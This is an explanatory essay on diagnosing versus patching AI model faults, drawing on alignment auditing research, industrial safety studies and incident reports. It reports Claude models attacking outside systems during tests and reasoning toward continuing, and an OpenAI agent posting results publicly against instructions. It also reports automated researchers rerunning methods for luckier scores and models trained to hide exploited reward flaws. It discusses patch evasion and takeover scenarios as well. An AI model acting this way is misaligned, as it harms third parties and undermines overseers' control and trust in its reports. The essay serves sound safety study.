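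The same fault produced their worst forecast. They predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times that. They blame this mainly on differences between the simulation and the live service. On average across all 20 categories, the method was also no better than assuming the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. It seems most useful when something has changed a lot, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

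### Auditing games

To check a diagnosis, researchers need models whose dispositions they already know. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden disposition and other teams try to work out what it is.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game in 2025. Their model was trained on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. It learned to exploit these flaws and to hide that it was doing so. Some documents claimed that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four human teams that investigated found the hidden objective.

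An AI investigator did less well at the same game. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single investigator found the objective 13% of the time, and it often failed because it had fixed on an early guess. When Anthropic ran many investigators and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. These figures may be somewhat high, because Anthropic had used this game to develop the investigator. Two tools were essential: one that searched the training data by meaning, and a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of "features" that each respond to particular kinds of text.

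Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model by training Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, on documents describing about 50 flaws. They rewarded it for exploiting most of these but held five back, and the finished model exploited those five as well. A disposition is therefore more than a list of habits, since an auditor who had listed every rewarded habit would still have missed these five.

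The rebuilt model was harder to expose. It would admit under questioning that it was exploiting the flaws before it was trained in concealment, but afterwards it almost never did, even when the questioner already knew the secret. Two tricks that had occasionally worked on the original model, including having it write the user's next message, also failed.

The model's internal activity was more revealing. One feature became active when the model added needless decimal places, recommended movies or urged people to vote, and when it read the documents about reward models. An auditor who saw this could guess that these odd habits were related. But the feature also responded to chemistry terms, and the researchers did not run a new game, so nobody knows whether an auditor would have understood what it meant.

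### A larger test with 56 models

A single planted objective is weak evidence about auditing in general. *AuditBench* therefore covers 14 hidden behaviors, including flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests. The researchers planted each behavior in four versions of the same model, one for each combination of two methods of teaching the behavior and two methods of training the model to conceal it.

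An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The researchers then gave it additional tools, one at a time.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behavior |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model that gives the target many texts to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model that gets the target to write users' messages | 53.2% |
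| A helper model that supplies the first words of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| A change to the target's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools did not read or alter the model's internal activity. Tools that did helped a little on the easier models but slightly hurt results on models with the stricter concealment training. The "honest" models often confessed to faults they didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads.

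The results for individual behaviors are more relevant to chatbots. The investigator reliably found flattery just by chatting, because the model flattered people openly. It had more trouble with a model that deferred to users even when they were wrong, which is close to the suspected fault in the shop's chatbot. It found the deference in 17 of 64 runs with chat alone, and in 41 of 64 when it also had the summaries of test conversations. The summaries did worse overall but better on this behavior, because they included longer conversations in which the deference had time to appear.

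Sheshadri and colleagues also found that having the evidence was often not enough. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that only produced the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. It failed at the third of the six steps, turning the evidence into the right hypothesis.

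On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, so a stronger one might do better. But real dispositions may be harder to find than planted ones, since planting usually involves brief training on a single theme.

The audits Anthropic runs on its own models before release have passed an easier test. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an AI auditor examined five models. They identified all three that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did.

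### Comparing a model before and after training

A developer who suspects a particular round of training has an advantage over the players of an auditing game, because they can compare the model before and after that round. Researchers call this model diffing.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models, each trained for a narrow purpose. They gave each model's versions from before and after that training 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and averaged the difference in internal activity over the first five tokens (words or parts of words). They then amplified this difference while the trained model was writing. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. When they asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began a cake recipe.

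An AI investigator with this information identified the general purpose of the training more than twice as well as one that could only chat with the models, and did over 30 times better on the details. But the difference mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the training. Commercial developers train on varied material, so they should expect much fainter traces. Minder and colleagues warn that narrowly trained models may be a poor guide to real ones.

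The comparison tools can also show differences that don't exist. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a test on an artificial model with known features. An apparent difference showed up when the tool had barely enough room for those features and vanished when it had plenty. Even a real difference may not come from the training under suspicion. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), another survey, describes a way to check this by adjusting the tool first to the new data and then to the new model, which separates their effects.

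Some newer methods are simpler. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that two models assign to each possible next token. These probabilities can shift noticeably before the model's answers look different, even on text unrelated to the new behavior. A developer might in principle see "goblin" becoming more likely before many users saw the word in the model's answers.

The cheapest method is to give both models the same prompts and have a language model describe how their answers differ. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found that an improved version of this method did about as well as one based on sparse autoencoders. It would suit a developer that has just rolled back an update, because the developer still has both versions and plenty of real messages to test them on. The shop could compare its March and April models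 this way for very little money.

### A cause Anthropic could not find

Unlike planted dispositions, which have a known cause, real ones may not have a single cause. In 2026, Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a faulty setup had left them connected.

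Anthropic's first explanation was that the models had attacked real targets because they thought everything was simulated, a claim that appeared repeatedly in their written reasoning. The company later tested this explanation on Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, by restarting it from points partway through the incident and changing the evidence. Making it clearer that the targets were real hardly changed the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model given the same evidence without the preceding events were also more likely to recognize it as real. Anthropic now thinks the model was interpreting the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and calls this "biased reasoning".

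The experiment improved the diagnosis. Better information should stop a model that is mistaken, but it often didn't stop this one, which favors the explanation that the model reasons toward finishing the task.

Anthropic searched its models and training data back to the Claude 4 series but found no definitive root cause. It found examples of biased reasoning during reinforcement learning, but they did not become more common as training went on, so the rewards did not seem to be directly encouraging it. OpenAI had run the same kind of check and found that mentions of goblins did become more common during training.

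Adding more training exercises aimed at good conduct reduced biased reasoning on a new test. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. A developer can therefore weaken a disposition without knowing where it came from, although not knowing the source makes it harder to predict when the disposition will return.

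Anthropic also admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The audits had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. This failure is more worrying than a low score on *AuditBench* because it occurred in the company's real audits of its own models.

### Automated researchers

If AI models can do some of the research, developers may be able to work on more faults. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes a system that retrained models to reduce sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to break its rules). *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a later, larger study of ten faults, including sycophancy, deception and hallucination.

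For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 read the existing research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one processor, and the copies could see one another's results. They worked for up to 48 hours to improve the model's scores on three to five public tests. The researchers kept another test hidden to check whether the improvement extended beyond the public ones.

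The best method for each of the ten faults also improved results on the hidden test. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly carried over to long adversarial conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing tool. Training against just one test did not produce gains that generalized. This fits the earlier worry about retraining the shop's chatbot only on polite refusals of refunds, and suggests that the retraining should at least include the lamp and several other subjects.

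The researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety. Anthropic reports that on the deception tests, the best automated method closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, and the best human idea closed 20%. The comparison is rather unfair to the humans, because they could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the automated figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The gains on sycophancy were smaller. In single runs that the researchers used to test parts of the system, the complete version closed 23.3% of the gap in one comparison and 29.4% in another.

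The retraining that produced the improvements may also have made the model worse at following instructions. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but their tests were small and could miss a drop of about 10 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for half of them. Any one of these drops could be chance, but it would be odd for all ten scores to fall by chance. If the effect is real, retraining could make a model less reliable at following its system prompt, and so weaken another of the developer's protections.

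A monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the AI reran the same method to try for a luckier score. The researchers did not report any of the 39 as a best method, but they note that their AIs were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

Chen and colleagues also tried the system on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, worked on all ten faults at once for about 60 hours and produced a version that scored 65% on the researchers' alignment audit. The version Anthropic released after full training scored 72%. This suggests that the approach can work on a leading commercial model, at least on faults that an audit already measures.

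The study is about treatment more than diagnosis. A person had already named each fault and chosen how to measure it, and the AIs did not have to find its cause. Chen and colleagues list unnoticed faults as the first problem their method cannot solve, because without a test the AIs have nothing to improve.

### Whether developers lack the tools

Developers now have some tools for diagnosing a model. OpenAI traced a habit to a particular reward, three of four human teams found an objective that Anthropic had hidden in a model, and automated researchers can now reduce many familiar faults in a couple of days. MIRI's claim that engineers can only patch local issues by trial and error is too strong for cases like these.

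It is still partly true for dispositions that are vague, hidden or new. The tools are much better at measuring a fault someone has already described than at suggesting what to look for, and better at reducing a fault than at explaining it. Even with the weights, the training data and its own interpretability researchers, Anthropic could not explain why its model reasoned as it did. For flattery or excessive agreement, a developer can now do most of the counting and testing fairly easily, but the fourth step, connecting the behavior to something in training, remains difficult and depends on records that only the developer has.

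## Whether relying on patches weakens the ability to diagnose

Tracing a behavior back to training takes good records and people who know how to use them. Critics of habitual patching expect a developer that always stops at the patch to end up short of both. Their argument combines three claims:

- A patch removes the pressure to investigate.
- People stay good at investigating only if they regularly work on real cases.
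- A developer that has neglected the skill cannot rebuild it quickly in a crisis.

The argument that relying on patches weakens diagnosis holds only if patches remove the pressure to investigate, diagnostic skill fades without practice, and developers can't rebuild that skill quickly when they need it. Nobody seems to have followed chatbot developers through enough faults to test this directly, so most of the evidence comes from hospitals, factories and software companies.

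### How fixing symptoms displaces the search for causes

Marais and Leveson, who described the relief valve with the misleading light, include "fixing symptoms rather than root causes" among the patterns that lead organizations toward accidents. At the furniture shop, it would go like this:

1. The chatbot promises unearned refunds, and the shop adds a filter for them.
2. The refunds stop, so the filter looks like a success.
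3. The pressure to find the cause falls. If nobody knew the cause to begin with, it also becomes harder to find, because the filter hides the symptoms that would have pointed to it.
4. The tendency to agree with customers remains and appears somewhere else, perhaps in promised delivery dates. The shop adds a filter for those, and the sequence starts again.

The managers in this story are behaving sensibly, because a filter is cheap and works at once, whereas searching for the cause costs more at first, takes longer to show results and may fail. Marais and Leveson offer the pattern as a preliminary tool for analyzing accidents. They illustrate it with examples but don't measure how common it is.

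Logging what the filter blocks would keep symptoms of the underlying problem visible. The loss of pressure to diagnose that problem is harder to prevent, because it results from the filter working.

Organizations can also run out of time for investigation. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, describe how this happens, based on more than a dozen case studies in industries such as chemicals, cars and semiconductors. In their account, an organization's output depends on the hours people work and on its capability, meaning the quality of its methods and equipment. Capability grows slowly when people spend time improving it and decays slowly when they don't.

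In what Repenning and Sterman call the capability trap, managers respond to low output by pressing people to work harder. Once people can't work longer hours, they take time from maintenance, training and the search for causes. Output rises immediately because capability takes months to decay. When it does, output falls again and managers apply more pressure.

The managers may never discover their mistake. Suppose they push for six more productive hours per person each week. Workers gain two by taking shorter breaks and four by skipping training and improvement work. The managers see the six extra hours but not where they came from, so they think their pressure was three times as effective as it was.

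Something similar could happen to a team that patches a chatbot. Suppose it has 40 hours a week, and one new fault appears each week and takes eight hours to patch. Each existing patch needs half an hour of checking a week, since it may stop working when the model changes. In its first two weeks the team has 63.5 spare hours, enough for a 60-hour diagnosis. If it puts off the diagnosis for a year, it has 52 patches to check and only six spare hours a week. Over the next 12 weeks, its spare time totals 39 hours and then runs out, so it can't finish the diagnosis unless it hires someone or stops checking its patches. An early diagnosis might have removed the cause of several faults, along with the need for their patches.

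These numbers are invented, and they suit a small business better than OpenAI, because a large developer can hire more people and a prompt edit may take one person an evening. Repenning and Sterman also describe an effect on careers that could matter at a company of any size. Organizations that depend on emergency work tend to promote the people who are good at it, and those people then favor others like themselves. Everyone can see the work of an engineer who stops a chatbot's flattery on a Sunday night, but an engineer who removes the cause before release has nothing similar to point to.

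### Nurses who worked around problems

Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, provide the most direct evidence of people fixing symptoms and moving on. They observed 26 nurses at nine hospitals for 239 hours and recorded 194 failures. Of these, 166 were problems that interrupted a nurse's work, such as missing medicines or broken equipment, and 28 were errors.

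For 93% of the problems, the nurses did only what they needed to do to continue caring for the patient. One nurse on a night shift ran out of clean linen and took some from another unit, including extra for her colleagues, which may have left the other unit short. Only 7% of responses addressed the cause, even though Tucker and Edmondson counted any action that drew attention to the problem as doing so. In one of these cases, a nurse who had received a child in the wrong kind of bed phoned the other unit's manager, beginning with an apology, to keep it from happening again.

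The nurses were skilled and conscientious, and most of the problems were simple. But the nurses had little spare time, and 70% of those interviewed thought their manager expected them to handle daily disruptions on their own. Seven of nine nurses also said they felt gratified when they worked around an obstacle. Tucker told the Harvard Gazette (2002) that the hospitals had no mechanism for learning from such failures.

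Tucker and Edmondson mostly chose hospitals known for excellent nursing, so ordinary hospitals might do worse, although one small community hospital accounted for about a third of the observation time. The study had no comparison group of nurses who could not use workarounds, so it cannot show whether quick fixes prevented investigation or whether such busy nurses would have investigated very little anyway.

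A product engineer at a chatbot company is in some ways like the nurse who ran out of linen. She can change the system prompt herself, but the cause may lie in training, which another team runs. If her edit works, she has no pressing need to tell that team. The comparison is weaker after the first day, because a nurse has another patient waiting, while a software company can pass the fault to someone whose job is to study it. Patients also rarely know where their sheets came from, whereas customers can complain publicly about a chatbot.

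The hospital study therefore supports the claim about pressure, at least for routine faults, but not the claim about skill. The nurses could have reported the missing linen, and Tucker and Edmondson did not find that they had lost the ability to do so.

### Software flaws that came back

Software companies also patch faults under pressure, and some of those faults return. Zero-days are flaws that attackers exploit before a fix is available. Stone (2022), a researcher on Google's Project Zero security team, counted 18 detected between January and mid-June 2022. At least nine were variants of previously patched flaws, and four of those were variants of flaws that attackers had exploited the year before.

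Some of the earlier patches blocked only the route that one known attack took. In Windows and in Chromium, the software behind the Chrome browser, attackers reached the original flaw by a different route. An iPhone patch checked whether a certain size was too large but not whether it was too small. Developers fixed a flaw in Apple's browser engine in 2013, undid the fix by mistake in 2016, and learned in 2022 that attackers were using the flaw.

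The shop's refund filter is like the patches that blocked a single route. The lost fix in the browser engine is like a line someone deletes while tidying a prompt, after everyone has forgotten what it was for.

Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) counted 17 variants among 41 exploited flaws for all of 2022, or 41%, compared with 25% in 2020. Google warns that defenders may have become better at recognizing variants. The count also includes only exploited flaws, so it doesn't measure what share of patches failed. A company could completely repair 990 of 1,000 flaws and still have most of its attacks come through the other ten.

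Incomplete patches are especially harmful in software because attackers exploit them. Beer (2022), another Project Zero researcher, says that attackers take the easiest route, and that slightly changing an old attack is often easier than finding a new flaw. Most chatbot users aren't looking for ways around patches. The comparison with software is much closer for harms that some users actively want, such as Grok's sexualized images.

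It isn't clear that the software companies had lost any skill. They employ some of the best security engineers, and a programmer can read the code that contains a flaw, which is much easier than reading a disposition from a model's weights. Stone recommends finding the underlying flaw, searching for similar ones and checking whether the proposed patch removes the cause, which she says requires investment, planning and staff. The companies were probably capable of this but had reasons to release something sooner.

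Delaying a fix can leave users exposed to attack. In October 2022 the chip designer ARM released a fix for a flaw that affected Android phones. Attackers were exploiting the flaw by November, but Android did not include the fix until April 2023. Google acknowledges that protecting people quickly can conflict with fixing the whole problem. A chatbot developer has an easier choice because it runs the service itself, so it can give every user a patch today and a repaired model in two months.

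Later figures are partly encouraging for people who favor added layers. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, so the total has not fallen much. But browsers accounted for less than 10% of the 2025 total, compared with 15 of 41 (about 37%) in 2022. Browser makers had added general defenses that make many flaws harder to exploit, including flaws nobody has found yet. Charrier and colleagues think these defenses are working, although attackers may also have become better at hiding. If the defenses explain the decline, a protective layer can help a great deal when engineers design it for a whole class of faults.

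### When investigations don't prevent recurrence

Investigating serious incidents has had disappointing results in hospitals. Many health systems require a root cause analysis after such an incident, a structured inquiry into how and why it happened. Their experience tests an assumption that critics of patching tend to make, that investigation would prevent more faults.

*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes a patient who received the wrong lens in routine cataract surgery. The inquiry found that two lenses had been in the operating room and that the double check had failed. The hospital wrote a new protocol making the surgeon responsible for choosing the lens, and it added training, better documentation and a poster. A year later, another surgeon at the same hospital chose the wrong lens and put it in another patient.

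Peerally and colleagues identify eight problems with these inquiries. Hospitals usually give the work to local staff, who may be reluctant to blame a colleague or a powerful department, whereas airlines and nuclear plants use trained investigators. The teams have deadlines of 60 days in the UK and 45 in the US, and can come to treat the report as the goal. They often recommend reminders instead of fixing faulty equipment or procedures. Peerally and colleagues also cite estimates that hospitals carry out only 45% to 70% of the recommended actions.

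Kellogg and colleagues (2017) reached a similar conclusion in *Our current approach to root cause analysis*. They reviewed 302 inquiries from eight years and found that several types of event recurred despite repeated inquiries. The inquiry teams most often proposed training, procedural changes and reminders about existing policy.

The idea of a single root cause can mislead an investigator. Accidents usually have several interacting causes, and Peerally and colleagues argue that the word "root" encourages people to stop at one. *Learning from safety science* (2023) makes the related point that in cybersecurity, a technical investigator is likely to find a technical cause and recommend a technical fix, while a sociologist might blame the same incident on the organization's culture. When Grok praised Hitler, xAI looked at its code and instructions and found the cause there, but a team that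 had started with the training data might have found a different one.

A developer that investigated every fault in this way could spend a lot of money and learn very little. Peerally and colleagues also warn against spending heavily to prevent one very rare event. But their evidence is a weaker argument against diagnosis than it may seem, because the hospital with the wrong lenses did find a plausible cause. It then responded with something much like a prompt edit, telling surgeons to be more careful. None of the measures Peerally and colleagues list would have kept the second lens out of the room.

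A chatbot developer can also test its explanation by retraining the model, but nobody can repeat an operation with only one lens in the room to see what changes.

Peerally and colleagues want to improve inquiries rather than end them, and they recommend professional investigators and studies that look for common causes across many incidents. A chatbot developer could follow this advice by patching most faults and having specialists study a group of them together a few times a year. The shop's bad refunds and its wrong answer about the lamp look like two small problems if different people deal with them, but reviewing them together is more likely to show that they are related.

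### Whether the skill fades, and how fast it returns

The claim that investigators need regular real cases is the least well supported of the three. Marais and Leveson discuss the idea that people need a minimum number of incidents to stay alert, but they apply it mainly to systems that are already extremely safe. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so investigators will still have plenty of faults to study.

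Organizations can let their safety work decline after a period of success. After NASA finished test flights of the Space Shuttle and declared it operational, several of its safety groups lost staff or responsibilities. The official inquiry into the 1986 Challenger disaster criticized the belief that routine flights would need less safety work. This case is evidence that managers cut safety groups when things seem to be going well, and such cuts can remove a skill faster than lack of practice would.

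BP's oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, is a counterexample to the idea that relying on patches weakens the ability to diagnose. Repenning and Sterman report that workers there had known for eight years how to stop the refinery from burning off butane as waste. When they did it, the work took two weeks, cost $5,000 and saved $1.5 million a year. They had kept the skill but hadn't used it because they believed they had no time or resources for improvements and that the problem was outside their control.

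But a refinery changes slowly, and the butane problem was much the same after those eight years. A chatbot developer replaces its models several times a year, and its researchers often change jobs. Methods that worked on the 2025 models might need adapting by 2027. This is a better reason to practice diagnosis regularly than the worry that individual researchers will forget what they know.

People can sometimes practice without a real fault. A team at the chemical company Du Pont turned its model of plant maintenance into a role-playing game, in which players who cut maintenance saved money for a while and then watched their plant decline. About 1,200 people had played by the end of 1992. At plants that adopted the wider program, the average time between pump failures rose by 12% each time operating experience doubled, compared with 5% at 23 similar plants that did not adopt it. Maintenance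 costs fell by 20% at the plants in the program and rose by 7% at the others. The plants that joined may have had keener managers, which could explain some of the difference.

Auditing games could give chatbot developers similar practice, although planted dispositions are only a partial substitute for real ones. A developer could also give new investigators a fault it has already diagnosed, such as the goblins, and see how far they get.

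The industrial evidence suggests that a developer can catch up in a crisis but should expect it to take a long time. The Lima refinery had cut costs in the 1980s and fallen into the capability trap. In 1994 it began using the game and investing in maintenance. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months because staff had to prevent future breakdowns while still repairing current ones. In 1996 BP put the refinery up for sale, then announced that it would close. The staff who stayed continued the work, the average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58, and a buyer took over in 1998.

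The threat of closure seems to have helped by giving the remaining workers a clear purpose. But they had begun two years before the announcement. If they had started only then, the expensive first months would have come when the refinery was already facing closure. Repenning and Sterman say that simple processes take a few months to improve and complex ones can take several years. NASA had less success. After the Challenger disaster, it reorganized its safety offices and gave them a more senior head, but Marais and Leveson note that many of the old weaknesses reappeared in the Columbia disaster in 2003.

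A large AI company in a crisis might recover faster than a refinery because it can hire experienced people, buy computing power and use automated researchers. But none of these can recreate deleted records, such as the withdrawn version, the drafts the filter blocked or the scores from the reward signals. The third claim is therefore much stronger for records than for skills. Keeping records costs far less than investigating every fault, so even a developer that rarely investigates has good reason to keep them.

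### Restoring service before looking for the cause

Companies that run large websites have dealt with the tension between patching and diagnosis for years. In site reliability engineering, a discipline that began at Google, engineers restore service first and look for the cause afterwards. During a serious outage, they switch to spare machines or go back to an earlier release, and try to preserve the logs as they do so.

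Afterwards they write a postmortem, an account of what happened, why, and what should change. Google's handbook lists a rollback as a common reason to write one. The patch then creates an obligation to investigate, which counteracts the loss of pressure that Marais and Leveson describe. Google also aims to limit routine operational work to half of these engineers' time, which is a sensible defense against the capability trap because it keeps emergencies from taking up all the hours they need for lasting improvements.

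Patches can also help the investigation. With the service working again, engineers can spend a few weeks on a test they would not attempt during an outage. A rollback gives them two versions to compare. OpenAI added its line about goblins to Codex while it was already removing the cause from training, and there is no sign that the patch slowed the repair.

At a large AI developer, a product team can also write the prompt edit while interpretability or safety researchers study the model, so patching doesn't have to take time away from diagnosis. The furniture shop can't do this because it has only one engineer.

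A separate team does not guarantee a good investigation, however. Marais and Leveson cite a study of nuclear plants that devoted considerable resources to such teams. The teams mostly chose a few immediate causes whose solutions were obvious, easy to implement, and acceptable to powerful people in the company. If a chatbot's flattery came from a reward signal that also made users return more often, a similar team might prefer to blame the system prompt.

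A fault in a model's behavior can also be harder to notice and trace than an outage. When a website goes down, people notice quickly, and its engineers can usually find the cause in code or settings. A slight change in a model's manner may go unnoticed for weeks, and the cause may lie in training that finished months earlier. Anthropic's search for the source of its models' biased reasoning, for example, ended without a definite answer. Developers can copy the restore-first rule fairly easily, but they should expect some postmortems to be inconclusive.

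### Legal duties to explain the cause

A developer without such a rule might still investigate if the law required it. The most demanding text is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Developers can choose to follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety and security chapter covers the most advanced models.

After a serious incident, a developer that has signed this chapter must report the chain of events and a root cause analysis. The analysis must describe the outputs that led to the harm and the factors that contributed to them, including any safeguard failures. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the type of harm, and the final one within 60 days after the developer resolves the incident. UK hospitals also have 60 days, so the warnings from Peerally and colleagues about rushed inquiries may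 apply here.

American state laws require less. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and normally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The report must include the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain-language description and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer does not have to say what caused the incident. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline but requires a similarly brief report.

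These duties all begin only after something grave has happened or nearly happened. The European definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, major damage to property and similar events, while California's focuses on catastrophic risks and models that escape their developers' control. Neither would cover the goblins or a chatbot that tells people their mediocre business plans are brilliant. A proven death linked to a chatbot's advice could qualify in Europe.

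The law therefore puts little pressure on developers to investigate low-stakes faults, which are the safest ones to practice diagnosing. Reporters and users sometimes apply that pressure, as users did when they asked OpenAI about the goblins. Lawsuits can force a company to hand over internal documents, but usually long after the fault, and a company that expects to be sued may become more cautious about recording what caused a fault.

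### What developers have published so far

If patching weakened diagnosis, developers' accounts of their chatbots' faults might show it. Five of the incidents already described give some idea of what those accounts contain.

| Incident | Immediate response | Cause published? | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 | Prompt edit, then rollback | Partly, with no single change isolated | About 5 days from first release to withdrawal |
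| Grok's praise of Hitler, July 2025 | Shutdown, then removal of instructions | Yes, though it may be incomplete | 16 hours until the shutdown |
| GPT-5 series goblins, 2025–26 | Retirement of a personality, then a prompt line | Yes | About 4 months from the first count to the retirement |
| Grok's sexualized images, January 2026 | Payment rule, then a block on some edits | No, only the measures | About 2 weeks until the block |
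| Claude Code's decline, spring 2026 | Reversal of two changes and a bug fix | Yes | More than a week to find and confirm the bug |

The table is weak evidence of a trend in either company's ability to diagnose problems, because the incidents differed in how hard they were to explain. OpenAI only partly explained its model's flattery in 2025 but traced the goblins to a particular reward a year later. Goblins, however, are far easier to count than flattery. xAI published a cause in July 2025 and none in January 2026, but in the second case it did not need to investigate the model to know that it had allowed Grok to make sexual images.

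The times are also not comparable, because some run until the company stopped the harm and one measures how long it took to find a bug. The goblins did so little damage that OpenAI had no reason to hurry, so we can infer almost nothing about its skill from the four months it took.

The companies also chose what to publish. A developer is more likely to describe an investigation that succeeded, or one forced by public embarrassment, than a fault it patched quietly and never understood. The habit critics worry about would consist mostly of those quiet patches, none of which would appear in the table. To detect it, an outsider would need one developer's complete list of behavioral faults over several years, with the date of each patch, whether anyone looked for the cause, and whether the fault came back.

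## Whether patches still suffice as the stakes rise

Nobody outside the companies has such a list. But in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts of incidents in which their models broke into other organizations' computers during tests. These accounts are a partial test of the prediction, made by critics of patching, that patches will not be enough when the stakes rise.

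The models were working as agents. An agent takes a series of actions with software, such as running programs or sending requests to other computers, and may continue for hours or days without anyone approving each step.

### Why a patch might fail against a capable agent

Suppose the furniture shop replaces its chatbot with an agent that can issue refunds, grant credit and send out new furniture. The shop has trained it to get customers to mark their complaints as resolved. When a customer wrongly claims that a $400 table came late, the agent has four options, with these invented results:

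| Action | Customers who mark the complaint as resolved | Cost to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | 95% | $400 |
| Store credit | 93% | $400 |
| Second table | 90% | $250 |
| Explaining the delivery record | 40% | Nothing |

Without a patch, the agent gives refunds. If the shop blocks refunds, the agent's next-best option is store credit, which costs just as much. If the shop blocks credit too, the agent sends a second table. The agent explains the delivery record only after a third patch, and the shop would probably write each patch only after losing money. A more capable agent would have more options. If it could edit the delivery record, it might change the date, which would defeat every filter that relies on the record.

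Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, calls this problem the nearest unblocked strategy. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains that when programmers add a penalty to rule out an AI's preferred action, the next-best action may be the most similar one that the penalty misses. In its example, an AI aims to make people happy. If it drugged people and its programmers penalized that drug, it might well switch to another drug. Such a penalty changes what the AI aims for, so the argument applies to narrow retraining as well as filters.

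The argument applies only to a system that compares ways of reaching a result. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that GPT-4o looked for another way to please people once it was prompted to be direct. A capable agent might behave more like the attackers who found new routes to software flaws that companies had already patched.

Patches could also fail because the harm is irreversible before anyone notices it. Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes how this could happen to fairly careful people. In the story, AI systems run factories, investments and much of the rest of the economy, and their training rewards results that look good to the people checking them. When people find a bad result, they correct the training and add better checks, and for a long time this works. But the problems the checks miss remain, and eventually the AI systems control the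 cameras and reports that people rely on.

Christiano did not present this story as the most likely future. He wrote that, compared with what he expects, alignment is harder in the story, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. He put the story at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. The people in it also retrain their systems, so the story is a warning about correcting only visible faults, whatever the method.

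### The reply that protections can grow with the stakes

Narayanan and Kapoor, who argued that safety is not a property of the model, gave an influential reply in their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They expect organizations to take years or decades to adopt AI for their most important work. An AI would first have to prove reliable in less important work, where people would discover any tendency to pursue goals in harmful ways. In the meantime, developers and their customers could strengthen protections outside the model, such as monitoring, limits on what it can access and automatic cut-offs.

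On this view, the shop would learn about the store credit long before it let the agent negotiate with suppliers. That is plausible, but gradual progress isn't enough. Somebody also has to notice the small failures, understand what they have in common and finish the new protections before the larger failures happen.

Problems may become harder to notice. Today, people who deploy an AI in a field usually have to understand that field fairly well. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano points out that AI may take over the work of deploying AI too, leaving people with a poorer understanding of what their systems are doing.

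### OpenAI's long-running model

The reply is strongest for the long-running model that OpenAI tried out internally before July 2026. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one test, a public programming contest, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on the company's internal chat. The contest instructions said to post them on a public website, and the model did. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The disclosure was harmless, but no patch could have made the information private again.

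OpenAI paused access, then looked for causes. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. Training the model to remember them kept it within its limits for longer. OpenAI also built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session, because steps that are each acceptable can lead to something nobody would approve. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor.

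This response combined a pause, a partial diagnosis, some repair and a new layer of safeguards. The replay is modest evidence that it worked, because OpenAI used only a few cases, published no catch rate and had designed the safeguards with those failures in mind.

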